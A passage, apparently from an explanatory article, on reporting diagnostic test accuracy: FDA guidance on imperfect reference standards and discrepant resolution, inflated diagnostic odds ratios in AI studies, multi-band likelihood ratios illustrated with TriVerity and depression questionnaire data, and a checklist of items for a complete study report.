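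| New test | Both positive | Only new test positive | Only older test positive | Both negative | Overall agreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 19 | 512 | 96.5% | 1,078 |
| B | 40 | 19 | 1 | 512 | 96.5% | 1,078 |

Test A is positive in 68% of people who test positive on the older test, and test B is positive in 98%. Both tests have the same overall agreement and the same odds ratio, although the FDA did not calculate the odds ratio. The FDA's objection to overall agreement therefore also applies to the DOR.

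The FDA also warns against a practice called discrepant resolution. Researchers compare a new test with an imperfect one, apply a better test only to the people on whom the two disagree, and then correct the table. The FDA's example follows 220 people whose true condition is known:

| What the new test is compared with | TP | FP | FN | TN | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true condition | 44 | 1 | 7 | 168 | 1,056 |
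| An imperfect test | 40 | 5 | 4 | 171 | 342 |
| The imperfect test, corrected where the two disagree | 45 | 0 | 1 | 174 | infinite |

(In the last two rows, the headings treat the comparison as the truth.) Comparing the new test with an imperfect one makes it look worse than it is, and the correction makes it look nearly perfect. Both tests were wrong about the same seven people, but nobody rechecked those results because the tests agreed. The correction can remove apparent errors but never reveal new ones, so it can only raise the odds ratio. Correcting the prostate biopsy results only where the model had missed a cancer would be the same mistake. Reviewers could estimate the number of shared errors by also checking a random sample of the agreements.

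The guidance also addresses problems that inflate DORs in AI studies. The FDA warns against testing only severe cases and very healthy people, the combination that raised the retinal model's DOR from 81 to 931. If healthy volunteers are not among a test's intended users, companies should report the volunteers' results separately and not call them specificity. The FDA also advises against discarding unclear results. One option is to calculate performance twice, counting unclear results first as positive and then as negative.

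The FDA has also planned guidance specifically for AI-enabled devices, including what companies should submit. The final version is on the B-list, the lower-priority of two groups in an FDA list of planned documents.

### Results in several bands

The FDA's 2007 guidance doesn't cover tests with more than two ordered results, but these can avoid much of the information loss that a single cut-off causes. Buturović, Mayhew and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Machine Learning Classifiers for Blood-based Diagnosis and Prognosis*, describe TriVerity, a test for emergency patients with a suspected infection. It measures the activity of 29 genes in the blood and gives separate scores for bacterial infection, viral infection and severe illness. Each score falls into one of five bands, from very low to very high. (The FDA had granted the system breakthrough designation, which offers faster review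 but is not permission to sell it.)

Each band has its own likelihood ratio:

LR of a band = share of people with the condition who fall in the band / share of people without it who fall in the band

The Thai depression questionnaire data show what this adds. Grouping the scores of the 19 people with depression and the 260 without it into four bands gives:

| Score | With depression | Without depression | Likelihood ratio | Share with depression |
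|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1 | 124 | 0.11 | 0.8% |
| 6–9 | 4 | 98 | 0.56 | 4% |
| 10–14 | 7 | 31 | 3.1 | 18% |
| 15–27 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 50% |

With a single cut-off at 10, everyone who scores 10 or more gets the same likelihood ratio, 5.0, and the same 27% chance of depression. The bands separate people with an 18% chance from people with a 50% chance. They also show that a score of 8 is only weak evidence against depression, while a score of 3 is strong evidence. However, the estimates for the bands are less precise, since the lowest band contains only one person with depression.

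Such a table has no single DOR. Dividing the highest likelihood ratio by the lowest gives about 124, but that compares only the people at the two ends, who make up half the sample. The DOR at a cut-off of 10 is 16.

Developers also have to choose several thresholds, which gives them more chances to fit the data too closely. Buturović and colleagues used a search algorithm that aimed for specific likelihood ratios in the lowest and highest bands. Those two ratios are therefore partly a design choice, and a study of new patients has to confirm them.

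### A complete report

These documents have different purposes, but their requests fit together. A study that met all of them would contain the following:

| Content | Who asks for it |
|---|---|
| Intended use, patients and reference standard | FDA, Collins and colleagues, Bossuyt and colleagues |
| The threshold or bands, and the reasons for them | Collins and colleagues; Bossuyt and colleagues ask for the definition |
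| The four counts | FDA |
| Sensitivity and specificity with intervals | FDA; optional for Van Calster and colleagues |
| AUROC | Van Calster and colleagues |
| ROC plot | FDA; optional for Van Calster and colleagues |
| Distribution of scores in people with and without the disease | FDA, Van Calster and colleagues |
| Calibration plot and net benefit | Van Calster and colleagues |
| Results for important subgroups | FDA, Collins and colleagues |
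| Missing results and how researchers handled them | FDA, Collins and colleagues, Bossuyt and colleagues |

Developers can't produce a calibration plot or a full ROC curve for a product that returns only a label. They can still calculate net benefit once someone has stated how harmful false positives and false negatives are.

None of these documents lists the DOR as an item to report, and a study that includes the four counts doesn't need to report it, because reviewers can calculate it from them. Reporting it beside sensitivity and specificity could still be useful when a study compares hospitals or readers. If two hospitals have different error rates but similar DORs, a difference in threshold is one possible explanation, which researchers can check against the ROC curves. Researchers who report a DOR should also give the threshold, the confidence interval and any correction for empty cells.
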